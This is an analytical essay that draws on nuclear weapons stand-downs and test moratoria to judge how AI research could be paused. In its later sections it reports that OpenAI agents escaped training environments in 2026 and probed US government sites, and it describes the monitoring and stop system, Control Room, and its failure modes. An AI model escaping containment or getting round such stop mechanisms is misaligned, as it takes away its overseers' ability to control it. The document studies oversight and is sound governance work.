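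## Stopping a state weapons complex: the nuclear record

The US government owns every American nuclear weapons laboratory and most of the factories that supply them, so it could order all the laboratories to stop, which nobody could do with the virus laboratories. This makes the weapons complex the closest available comparison for a single centralised AI laboratory. The government has closed individual sites, and it has twice stopped nuclear test explosions across the whole complex, from 1958 to 1961 and since 1992.

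### One command over eight sites

The complex grew out of the Manhattan Project and now belongs to the Department of Energy. Since 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the department, has run it. Universities and companies manage the sites under contract. The list of eight main sites in the table comes from *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

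| Site | Main work |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing warheads; plutonium work |
| Livermore, California | Designing warheads |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Engineering the non-nuclear parts |
| Pantex, Texas | Assembling and dismantling warheads |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Making uranium parts |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Making non-nuclear parts |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Supplying tritium, a gas that makes warheads more efficient |
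| Nevada Test Site | Test explosions until 1992, smaller experiments since |

Most of these sites do something that no other site does, so closing one can hold up work at the rest. The main exception is warhead design, which both Los Alamos and Livermore do. Livermore opened in 1952, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. The two laboratories have competed for design work and checked each other's results ever since. The University of California ran both for decades, and still did when GAO published *Mission Support Challenges Remain at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2004).

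Forethought warns that teams inside a single AI project could race one another. The two nuclear weapons laboratories are a precedent, and the government set up their rivalry on purpose. The rivalry did not weaken the chain of command, and both laboratories stopped testing when President Eisenhower suspended it in 1958.

The Soviet Union also had two design laboratories under one ministry, in the closed cities of Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70. These cities did not appear on public maps, and nobody could enter them without permission. The ministry provided the housing, schools and shops as well as the jobs. A scientist who disagreed with the work had no rival employer to join and no legal way to tell the public.

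The test sites were harder to isolate. The main one was at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, then a Soviet republic. Radioactive gas leaked from a test there in February 1989 and set off mass protests. The military carried out its last test at the site that October, and the republic's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev, closed it in August 1991. By then Moscow had carried out one more test, on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Kazakhstan could stop the part of the programme on its own territory, but it could not stop the whole programme. The Emirati government would be in a similar position if it shut OpenAI's data centre.

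### Los Alamos in 2004

On 7 July 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. According to laboratory officials, employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to hide what had happened. On 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, suspended all work except what he had specifically designated as critical. The laboratory's contract allowed such a suspension, and he did not need a vote, though he consulted NNSA and the University of California first.

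Investigators later found that the two disks had never existed. The inventory listed numbers for disks that nobody had made, and employees falsified records to cover up the mistake. So Nanos had stopped the whole laboratory partly because of a false alarm, though the laser injury was real and the number of reportable incidents had been rising.

Managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first.

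| Risk | Activities | Examples | All allowed to resume by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Administration, unclassified computing | 18 August 2004 (33 days) |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | 16 December 2004 (5 months) |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 27 May 2005 (over 10 months) |

Some dangerous work never stopped, because managers exempted anything they considered essential to the laboratory's mission or safety and let it continue under special supervision. This included explosive tests for a Navy warhead with a tight schedule. If an AI pause also exempted urgent work, it could exempt the projects that made the pause necessary.

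Other work moved to other sites: Los Alamos scientists went to Sandia, Y-12 and Kansas City to finish tests under those sites' safety approvals, and two other laboratories took over tests of parts for an X-ray machine. The supercomputers at Los Alamos kept running throughout, and Livermore and other laboratories could use them, but Los Alamos's own scientists could not do classified computing until mid-September. A stop order for an AI laboratory would have to cover both its staff and its machines, because the staff could work elsewhere and outsiders could use the machines.

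The suspension also held up sites that had done nothing wrong. Sandia needed a component from Los Alamos to build neutron generators, which help to start a nuclear explosion. It had 60 days' stock of the component and ended up making 300 fewer generators than planned. On 23 July, a week after the stop at Los Alamos, the Deputy Secretary of Energy extended part of it to the whole department, ordering every office and site to stop using its most sensitive classified disks until it had counted them. Almost all the offices and sites had resumed within six weeks.

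Nobody knows what the suspension cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, but it had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the suspension, and it left out some support costs. NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million by counting each unit as idle until all of its work had resumed. The government paid nearly all of the bill and disputed only $14.3 million, so the University of California bore little of the cost. A government could compensate AI companies in the same way, but it would have to cover lost sales as well as wages.

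By September 2005, almost all of the laboratory's programmes had caught up, and its weapons programmes had changed only one major delivery date. Some staff had worked overtime, and managers had cut the time for analysing test results. While their experiments were on hold, scientists had also written papers, planned and cleared a backlog of safer work. AI researchers could use a pause in much the same way, so a six-month pause might delay progress by less than six months. If they made up the time by cutting back on checks, the restart would be more dangerous.

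### Rocky Flats and the missing plutonium cores

From 1952, the Rocky Flats plant near Denver made the plutonium cores, or pits, for the whole American nuclear stockpile, at times as many as 2,000 a year. On 6 June 1989, armed agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to investigate suspected environmental crimes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Manufacturing Nuclear Weapon "Pits"* (2014), the Department of Energy suspended pit production there later that year, then ended it permanently. No other plant could take over, so the United States stopped making pits.

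The plant had bottlenecks of its own. Medalia (2014), in *U.S. Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production Options for Congress*, quotes a press report on an earlier accident that exposed three workers to plutonium dust. The department closed the building where it happened, the country's only source of reprocessed plutonium, and most of the plant stopped. A $225 million replacement building had run for one month in 1982 before the department shut it because the new process did not work.

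The agents who carried out the 1989 raid were outside the weapons programme's chain of command. They were enforcing environmental law and did not need the consent of anyone who wanted more plutonium pits. A single centralised AI laboratory would be easier to stop if another agency had a similar right to enter it.

The department at first considered reopening Rocky Flats. It then spent decades planning replacements, but according to Medalia it had not completed any of them as of 2014. The first plan was for a smaller complex that would be working early in the twenty-first century. The next was for a plant that could make 125 to 450 pits a year, but Congress removed its funding. Los Alamos made 11 pits for the stockpile in 2007, the first in 18 years. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon "Pit" Production* (2015) gives a total of 29 since 1989, fewer than Rocky Flats had made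 in an average week at its peak.

Large-scale production has still not resumed. In April 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" making pits (Salem 2026, *EnergySec*). The government is building a second plant at Savannah River and expects to finish it in September 2035 (Arms Control Association, *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*). The plant's main building alone has a budget of $23.5 billion (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026).

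Part of the difficulty was practical. *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (Buffer, 2003) describes how the sudden shutdown left large quantities of plutonium in the plant. According to Katharine Coggeshall, a writer at Los Alamos, the plant's welding procedures, notebooks and drawings went into hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault and were nearly forgotten. But the government was also in no hurry. The Cold War was ending, and in 1992 President George H. W. Bush cancelled the warhead that Rocky Flats had been making pits for. After 2007, Los Alamos could have made about ten pits a year, but the military did not ask for them. The 37 years since the raid are therefore weak evidence of how fast a determined government could have rebuilt.

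### Whether a hard restart makes leaders reluctant to stop

A leader who doubts that work can restart has a good reason not to stop it, but the nuclear record gives only mixed support to this idea. The Department of Energy had not yet decided to close Rocky Flats when it suspended work there, so the suspension shows little about how leaders behave when they expect a stop to be permanent.

A later and more informative case came in June 2013, when the director of Los Alamos paused most work in its plutonium building because precautions against an accidental chain reaction were weak. A full restart took more than three years. The director paused the work even though the building was the only place in the country that could make pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. However, the military had no urgent need for new pits at the time.

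Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, argue that NNSA is cutting corners on safety to speed up production. If they are right, leaders become reluctant to close a site for safety reasons when they badly want what it produces and can't get it elsewhere. The Savannah River plant would provide a second production site, making it easier to close either one for safety reasons, but halting national production would then require closing both.

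AI research would be much easier to restart than Rocky Flats, since a training run can continue from its last saved copy. A laboratory that paused would mainly risk losing its staff and its place in the queue for chips. Its leaders would therefore have less to fear from ordering a pause, but rivals would have more reason to worry that work could suddenly resume. Negotiators could make a pause more durable by slowing the restart, for instance by committing research chips to customers on long contracts, but leaders might then be less willing to agree to it.

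### How the 1958 moratorium began

The first halt to nuclear testing began without a treaty. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both countries carried on testing. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect violations of a ban. On 22 August, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year once negotiations on a treaty opened on 31 October.

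The two months' notice led to a rush of tests. The United States ran a last series in Nevada in September and October, mostly to find out whether new warheads could explode by accident, and stopped on 31 October. The Soviet Union ran two more tests in early November before it stopped too. AI companies might also rush to finish training runs if they knew two months ahead when a pause would start.

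The moratorium consisted of separate public statements that did not define a nuclear test or provide for inspection. Eisenhower's one-year promise expired at the end of 1959. He announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first, and that laboratory experiments on weapons would continue. France, which had not promised to refrain from testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

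### The experiments at Los Alamos during the moratorium

By then, Los Alamos had found a problem in weapons already in service. A warhead contains ordinary high explosive, which a fire or a plane crash might set off. Designers want to be sure that such an accident would not also cause a nuclear explosion. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt 1987), an official Los Alamos history, describes how staff reviewed the last tests and reported in June 1959 that several systems might not be safe. The doubts covered four weapons that had entered service in 1958.

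The obvious solution was to redesign the weapons and test them, but the moratorium ruled out tests. Los Alamos proposed hydronuclear experiments instead. These use high explosive to compress an amount of uranium or plutonium far too small for a nuclear explosion. The laboratory would begin with so little that no chain reaction could occur, then add more in small steps.

The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted to be sure that the President understood what he was approving. Eisenhower agreed to the experiments at the end of 1959, on the basis that they were "not a nuclear weapon test". The energy from nuclear reactions was not to exceed that of one pound of high explosive. Los Alamos did 35 experiments underground at a remote site between January 1960 and the summer of 1961. Most released energy equivalent to a hundredth of a pound or less, and the largest four-tenths of a pound.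 Livermore did fewer, in Nevada. Hardly anyone outside the laboratories knew about the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, mentioned them in a memoir in 1976.

The experiments confirmed that some of the weapons were unsafe. For one type, Los Alamos had a safer design, fully tested before the moratorium, so it could modify the existing stock. In 1966 a bomber carrying weapons of this type crashed at Palomares in Spain, and the high explosive in at least one of them went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that without the change, a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely. Another type had no tested alternative, so its repair had to wait until full testing resumed.

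An AI pause could create the same conflict. If developers found a dangerous flaw in a model that customers were already using, the best repair might be training that the pause forbids. In 1960, the United States allowed the experiments under a numerical limit and with Eisenhower's personal approval. But Eisenhower did not tell the Soviet Union, which had no say in whether the experiments counted as tests. If it had discovered them, it could have accused the United States of cheating. Parties to an AI pause could avoid this by agreeing on exceptions for repairs before the pause begins.

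### The Soviet return to testing

On 10 July 1961, while test-ban negotiations continued in Geneva, Nikita Khrushchev told Soviet weapons scientists that nuclear testing would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mainly help the Americans. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues, and Sakharov kept working on the tests.

The Soviet government announced its decision on 30 August and exploded the first device on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including one of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion in history. No country could have organised such a series in two days. Soviet scientists had spent part of the moratorium preparing experiments to carry out in succession.

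President Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests, which could measure larger weapons, until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet Union. Part of that delay was political, because Kennedy did not announce his decision until March.

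The American laboratories let much of their ability to test lapse during the moratorium. According to Thorn and Westervelt, much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had moved to other work within its first year. The team that the laboratory assembled for the hydronuclear experiments restored some of that expertise, which helped Los Alamos resume testing quickly.

### Readiness to resume

If a party to a pause can restart quickly, it loses little when another party cheats, so it can risk keeping its promise for longer. The cheat also has less to gain. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The heads of the American armed forces supported it on condition that the country kept strong weapons laboratories and stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere. Without that readiness, it might have been harder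 to get the Senate to approve the treaty.

But a rival may not be able to tell whether a country is preparing to respond or to break the pause first. Readiness also makes it easier for a leader to abandon a pause after a political quarrel, because the equipment and staff are already in place. A country that is better prepared than its rival may be tempted to resume testing first, as the Soviet Union did in 1961. It had more than 50 tests planned, while the United States had to rebuild its teams.

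Readiness to resume testing causes least concern when it is roughly equal on both sides. If both need two weeks to restart, neither gains much by surprising the other. But if one needs two weeks and the other needs 18 months, the first could finish a whole series of tests before the other could respond with its own. American readiness fell considerably after the Cold War. GAO reports that Los Alamos was working towards being able to resume underground tests within 18 months of a president's order, and that the laboratory's 2004 suspension of operations delayed that work.

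AI companies would be far readier than that, because they could move chips from serving customers back to research within days. Planning would be more useful preparation, and harder to see. Researchers could design training runs and experiments during the pause, as Soviet scientists planned their tests, and start them all the day it ended. An agreement could limit how many chips stay available for research, but no practical rule could prevent planning. The response window would then depend mainly on how soon the others noticed.

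### The laboratories' influence on test-ban policy

Presidents had to ask the weapons laboratories whether the country could manage without tests, although the laboratories had an interest in the answer. In June 1957, Lawrence and Teller told Eisenhower that more testing would produce bombs with almost no radioactive fallout. Later that year, Eisenhower brought a science advisory committee into the White House, which gave him other scientists to consult. The committee concluded in 1958 that an end to testing would be to America's advantage, and its advice helped bring about the moratorium.

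The laboratories had more success with Jimmy Carter. During talks on a complete ban in the late 1970s, American officials argued at length over which experiments it should allow. They settled on a limit of 100 pounds of high-explosive equivalent, 250 times the yield of the largest experiment at Los Alamos during the moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt write that the laboratories' experience during the moratorium drove much of this debate, although most participants had never heard of the experiments. In 1978 the directors of both laboratories also urged Carter not to give up testing. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos later claimed that they had talked him out of proposing a treaty.

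Livermore and Los Alamos competed over designs, but neither wanted a ban, so having a second laboratory did not give presidents a second opinion on whether to accept one. Similarly, two rival AI teams in a national project might check each other's models well and still agree that both should keep going. A government would need advisers who, like Eisenhower's, understood the work but did not depend on it.

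The laboratories' case was partly self-interested, but it also had merit, because the moratorium had delayed the repair of a dangerous weapon. Thorn and Westervelt add that when testing resumed, it revealed reliability problems that hydronuclear experiments could not have found. Both men wrote for Los Alamos, however, and their history describes the drawbacks of a moratorium without weighing them against its benefits.

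### Work for the laboratories after 1992

The United States carried out its last nuclear test on 23 September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton extended. In 1995, Clinton went further than Carter and backed a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size, which would rule out most of what the laboratories had asked for in the 1970s.

In return, the government gave them a large programme called stockpile stewardship, which keeps existing warheads safe and reliable without test explosions. Los Alamos studies how plutonium ages, uses powerful X-rays to photograph mock warheads as they implode, and compares computer models with data from old tests. It also takes part in subcritical experiments in Nevada, which use plutonium without producing a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to Nuclear Watch, a group that campaigns against the weapons programme,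 nuclear weapons work made up 79 per cent of the money the Department of Energy requested for Los Alamos in 2005.

Stewardship gave scientists a reason to stay and the laboratories a reason to tolerate the moratorium. It also gave the laboratory directors a formal role in deciding whether the moratorium should continue, because each year they assess whether any weapon needs a nuclear test. No director is publicly known to have called for one in these assessments. But when the Senate considered the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, the directors would not promise that stewardship would succeed, and the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48.

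An AI pause could offer capability researchers similar work, such as studying how existing models behave, repairing their flaws and testing safeguards. This work would keep researchers happy and teams together, and give the company results to show from the pause. However, the researchers would also learn a great deal about how to build stronger models and would be ready to resume building them, just as stewardship preserved the skills of weapons designers.

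### Testing in late 2026

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Clinton backed, is 30 years old and still not in force. It has 179 ratifications, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), but it cannot take effect until nine particular states, including the United States, ratify it. The largest nuclear powers have each stopped testing voluntarily.

On 29 October 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the order was unclear, because the Department of Energy does the testing and already runs many kinds of non-explosive test. In 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test explosion in June 2020. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech by the head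 of a group that supports the test-ban treaty, calls the seismic data inconclusive.

The United States had not resumed as of that speech on 9 October 2026. Russia's foreign ministry said in September that Russia was still observing its own moratorium and called Trump's order a direct threat to that moratorium, according to *Захарова* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT.

The United States has the most to lose from a return to testing. It has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it has the most data for its computer models. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists agree other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. The halt in testing has preserved the American lead for 34 years because the main rivals stopped too.

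## Stopping work at an AI company

The chief executive of an AI company can order its research to stop, much as the director of Los Alamos did in 2004. OpenAI stopped parts of its research twice in 2026, in August and from 20 September to 1 October. Both pauses followed incidents in which its AI agents escaped the environments where the company was training or testing them. The pauses show how a stop order works inside a frontier company and where it can fail, but they show little about whether rivals would stop together, because OpenAI acted alone.

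### The pauses of August and September

The August pause mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Models at this stage often run code and use tools such as web browsers, so they can do more damage than models learning from stored text. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for stopping. On 7 August, the company concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the Critical level defined in its rules. It suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

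Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly because OpenAI needed them to check its new safeguards. It moved safety research to more secure systems first, and many other Astra jobs had to wait until they could be moved. In July, OpenAI had already stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided one by one which could resume. Los Alamos had restarted its work in a similar way in 2004.

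The September pause was broader. According to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI first stopped the run in which the agent had reached the internet, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model to produce output.

That wording is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training of those models. If it applies to the whole list, OpenAI could have continued pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict stored text. Companies in a coordinated pause would have to agree beforehand on whether it covers pretraining, because a company that continues pretraining is still building a stronger model.

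| | August | 20 September to 1 October |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release; the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | 11 days |
| What continued | Smaller training runs and tests | Work on less capable models |
| Condition for restarting | Stronger security and monitoring | A repair to the network controls and further attempts to break through them |

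Neither pause suspended existing products, and both were short compared with the gaps between developers. OpenAI's eleven-day pause was about an eighth as long as Moonshot's 93-day lag, so OpenAI risked little of its lead over Moonshot, though it may have lost ground to Anthropic and Google. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

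### From the alarm to the chips

OpenAI's first attempt to stop the September run failed. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. The run seems to have lasted about two hours longer than those rules allowed.

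In November, the company described a central system for stopping research jobs in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or suspends the job itself.
2. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
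3. The next time the job asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects every request until Control Room is working again. An agent therefore can't keep running by disabling the system that would stop it, but a technical fault could halt all of OpenAI's frontier research.

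The 35 seconds cover only the last step. The August rules set a target of 30 minutes for an alert after the monitoring system detects a problem and give staff another 30 minutes to investigate, so a stop that waits for human judgement could take an hour. That might be too slow for an agent that is already attacking other computers, but it hardly matters for a coordinated pause that lasts months.

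For such a pause, Control Room's tracking of jobs across the company would be more useful. It already covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs that use model output, and OpenAI is extending it to the rest of its research. Neither managers nor outside inspectors could be sure that everything had stopped unless they knew what was running. Customer-facing services run on a separate system with its own shut-off, so OpenAI could stop research and keep ChatGPT available.

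On this description, Control Room would not stop pretraining, which is an important gap for a coordinated pause. Refusing output stops reinforcement learning because the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them, but pretraining doesn't need the model to produce anything. Managers would have to end pretraining jobs through the software that assigns work to chips, or have the data centre cut the power.

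### Saving the work and permitting a restart

When a training run stops, managers must decide whether to resume it later from the last saved copy of the model. In September, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet and planned a new run with better safeguards against misbehaviour. This wasted the compute already spent, but it avoided building on a model that might have learned to get around restrictions. The other runs could continue from their saved copies.

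OpenAI set the conditions for its own restart and judged whether it had met them. It published a detailed account of its new defences, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended. Rivals in a coordinated pause would want this kind of evidence before anybody restarted.

OpenAI changed its position on restarts while the September pause was still in force. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wants these documents to become safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of an activity, like those that aviation and nuclear engineers use. It calls this an aspiration because new abilities in AI models are hard to predict.

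By November, some of this had become company practice. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually look for ways out. A model also needs one review before staff may use it and another before release. OpenAI can stop at either review, but it still decides for itself whether a model has passed.

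### Who has the authority to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for any organisation that claims it can stop a dangerous system. The organisation should publicly name the person who decides, give the date when the arrangement took effect, provide a number that outsiders can measure, and identify a stop that it has used or tested under independent observation. If it has never stopped anything, it should say so.

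OpenAI passes parts of this test. It has given dates for its September pause and figures for its response times. It has also used its authority to stop work, although the automatic shutdown failed. Its account of the August pause does not name the person who made the decision. The account describes the duties of the safety, security and research teams, but otherwise refers only to the company as a whole. OpenAI could also arrange for an independent observer to watch a test of Control Room without slowing any research.

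OpenAI's formal rules give the final decision to its managers. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is revising, an advisory group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership may reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. In a report on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that this committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, but that power may not include stopping training.

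A board may also have less power in practice than on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days. This suggests that directors would find it hard to impose an unpopular pause on employees who could do the same work elsewhere, although the dispute was not about a particular training run.

At the other companies, the power to stop work depends more on the owners. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, so each could stop his company's research, but his board could not easily force him to. Demis Hassabis could stop a project at Google DeepMind, but he answers to Google's management. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors. It could replace a board that refused to stop dangerous work, though probably not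 fast enough for an emergency.

| Who | What they could stop | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety, security and research teams | A run, if they cannot rule out a real danger | Yes, by hand in September after the automatic stop failed |
| A company's top managers | All its research | OpenAI's two pauses |
| OpenAI's board committee | A release | No known stop to training |
| Cloud owners | A tenant's work in their own data centres | No known stop for safety reasons |
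| US government | A product; it has no training licence to suspend | Temporary ban on Claude Fable |

Anthropic has not made a comparable pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevent the behaviour that made OpenAI stop. They may, but without a pause or a public test, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could stop work quickly.

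Written promises to stop are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before a company has suitable protections. These promises are weaker if the company can change the conditions. For instance, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it.

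In November 2026, Amodei proposed giving the government part of this authority. The second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Officials could stop a particular training run even if the company's managers wanted to continue, but this would not be a general pause, which Amodei opposes.

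### A protocol for a government project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which draws on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance, proposes a much more detailed procedure for a centralised American project. Even junior technical staff could order a halt to a training run if they suspected an extreme and imminent danger. They would contact one designated person, who would carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns in this role, and whoever held it would have no contact with the model, in case the model had learned to manipulate people.

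A longer stop would need approval from more senior people. For example, the staff who asked for the stop might have an hour to justify it in a report to the project's compliance and risk teams. If those teams took the danger seriously, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would decide whether to resume work, unless someone at a lower level had already resolved the concern.

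This design limits the harm from false alarms by making short stops easy and long ones harder. An employee could still sabotage the project by repeatedly halting it for an hour at a time. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a safer alternative, in which staff may only request a pause, but this would be too slow if a model could become uncontrollable within hours, which is disputed.

The President could also order an immediate halt, for instance if a rival state threatened war over the project. The data centres would have no outside connection, so the President could not use a remote switch and would have to go through the designated person. This isolation protects the project from hackers, but it makes a stop order depend on one employee answering and obeying. Given OpenAI's experience in September, it would be sensible to add a second designated person and a manual way to cut the power. A system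 like Control Room could still work inside the isolated network.

The project would need permission to continue even if nobody had raised an alarm. Its technical teams would present a safety case before and after pretraining, before staff used the model, and before giving the model any new access. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step. If the board were divided, work would stay stopped, whereas a divided board at a private company usually leaves managers free to continue.

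Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Following the procedure strictly would therefore probably lead to pauses, perhaps long ones. The project's leaders would be under pressure to accept a weaker argument, especially if they feared a rival was close behind.

Very little of the procedure needs a single national laboratory.

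| Part of the procedure | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|
| Halts by junior staff, a duty officer and escalating approval | Any company, immediately |
| A safety case and a supermajority vote before each stage | Any company whose owners agree |
| The same danger thresholds for all domestic frontier research | A central project, or separate companies under one law or binding agreement |
| A board whose decisions have legal force | A project or regulator with powers from Congress |
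| A halt ordered by the President | A central project, or companies if the law gave the President that power |

A company that adopts the first two parts alone has a reason to relax them when a competitor catches up. A central project would have no domestic competitor, but a law could remove much of the same pressure without a merger. The law would also need somebody in government ready to use it.

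### Four legal limits on a company's pace

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tentatively proposes four limits that the US government could impose on separate companies. It came out a week after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter.

| Limit | What a company would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Use all its compute to serve customers, or leave it idle | Safety research that needs compute stops too |
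| Compute minimums | Give 70 per cent to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research | The remaining 5 per cent buys more research as total compute grows |
| Lag | Use only models that finished training at least nine months ago for AI research | Someone has to decide what counts as AI research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep its estimated risk of existential catastrophe below, for example, 1 per cent a month | The estimate depends on the assessors' judgement |

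The government could impose the full pause first, because that needs little preparation, and later replace it with either the minimums or the lag. A company could still prepare to restart by generating training data before the pause began. Its engineers could also find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

Under the compute minimums, a company might disguise research as customer service. For example, another firm could pay to run the company's model, use the answers to create training data and sell that data back to the company. The proposal would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. It relies on publication to discourage companies from passing off capability research as safety research, because a company that did so would pay for the research and share the results with its competitors. Requiring too much disclosure could make the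 safety work less useful, because companies would avoid testing their secret methods. The government would start with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent and increase it once the rules worked.

The nine-month lag uses the same idea as Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days but is at least three times as long. A company could train and sell a new model while its own researchers worked with an older one. This would delay when a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. The lag slows research most when each model is much better than the last. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate its own development might accept the lag, since they would expect it to slow research only a little.

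The AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best option if the government carries it out well. Several outside groups would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average. A company could go faster if it had good evidence of safety, or meet the limit with safer but more expensive methods. But the government could misuse the system to punish a company it disliked, which is a realistic worry after the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic. Compute minimums would give officials less discretion.

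One per cent a month is also a high risk. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42 per cent, close to the project's 40 per cent target. If the slower pace stretched the period to 30 months, the same monthly risk would bring the chance to 60 per cent. The monthly ceiling would have to fall as development slowed, or the extra time would cancel the benefit.

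Even this ceiling could be hard to meet. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without further safety research. A laboratory that devotes all its compute to the task needs 2.9 months to halve the danger, so getting down to the ceiling would take at least 17 months.

### An example with one million chips

Suppose a company has one million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as Meta used at the end of 2025, and starts by dividing it in the same way as the racing laboratories in Gan's model. The minimums of 70 and 25 per cent would change that division as follows.

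| Use | Before | Under the minimums | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 450,000 | 700,000 | +250,000 |
| Safety research | 50,000 | 250,000 | +200,000 |
| Capability research | 500,000 | 50,000 | −450,000 |

Capability research loses nine-tenths of its chips but would slow by less than that. If quadrupling the compute doubles the speed of research, as in Gan's example, the company would still progress at about 32 per cent of its former speed. Some safety research also makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that this has the same effect as another 5 per cent of compute, which raises the speed to 45 per cent.

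The limit would also weaken over time. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so after about 20 months the company's 5 per cent would again amount to 500,000 H100-equivalents. A government that wanted to keep research slow would have to reduce the share or limit total compute. The AI Futures Project would regularly measure how capable the models had become and adjust the minimums accordingly.

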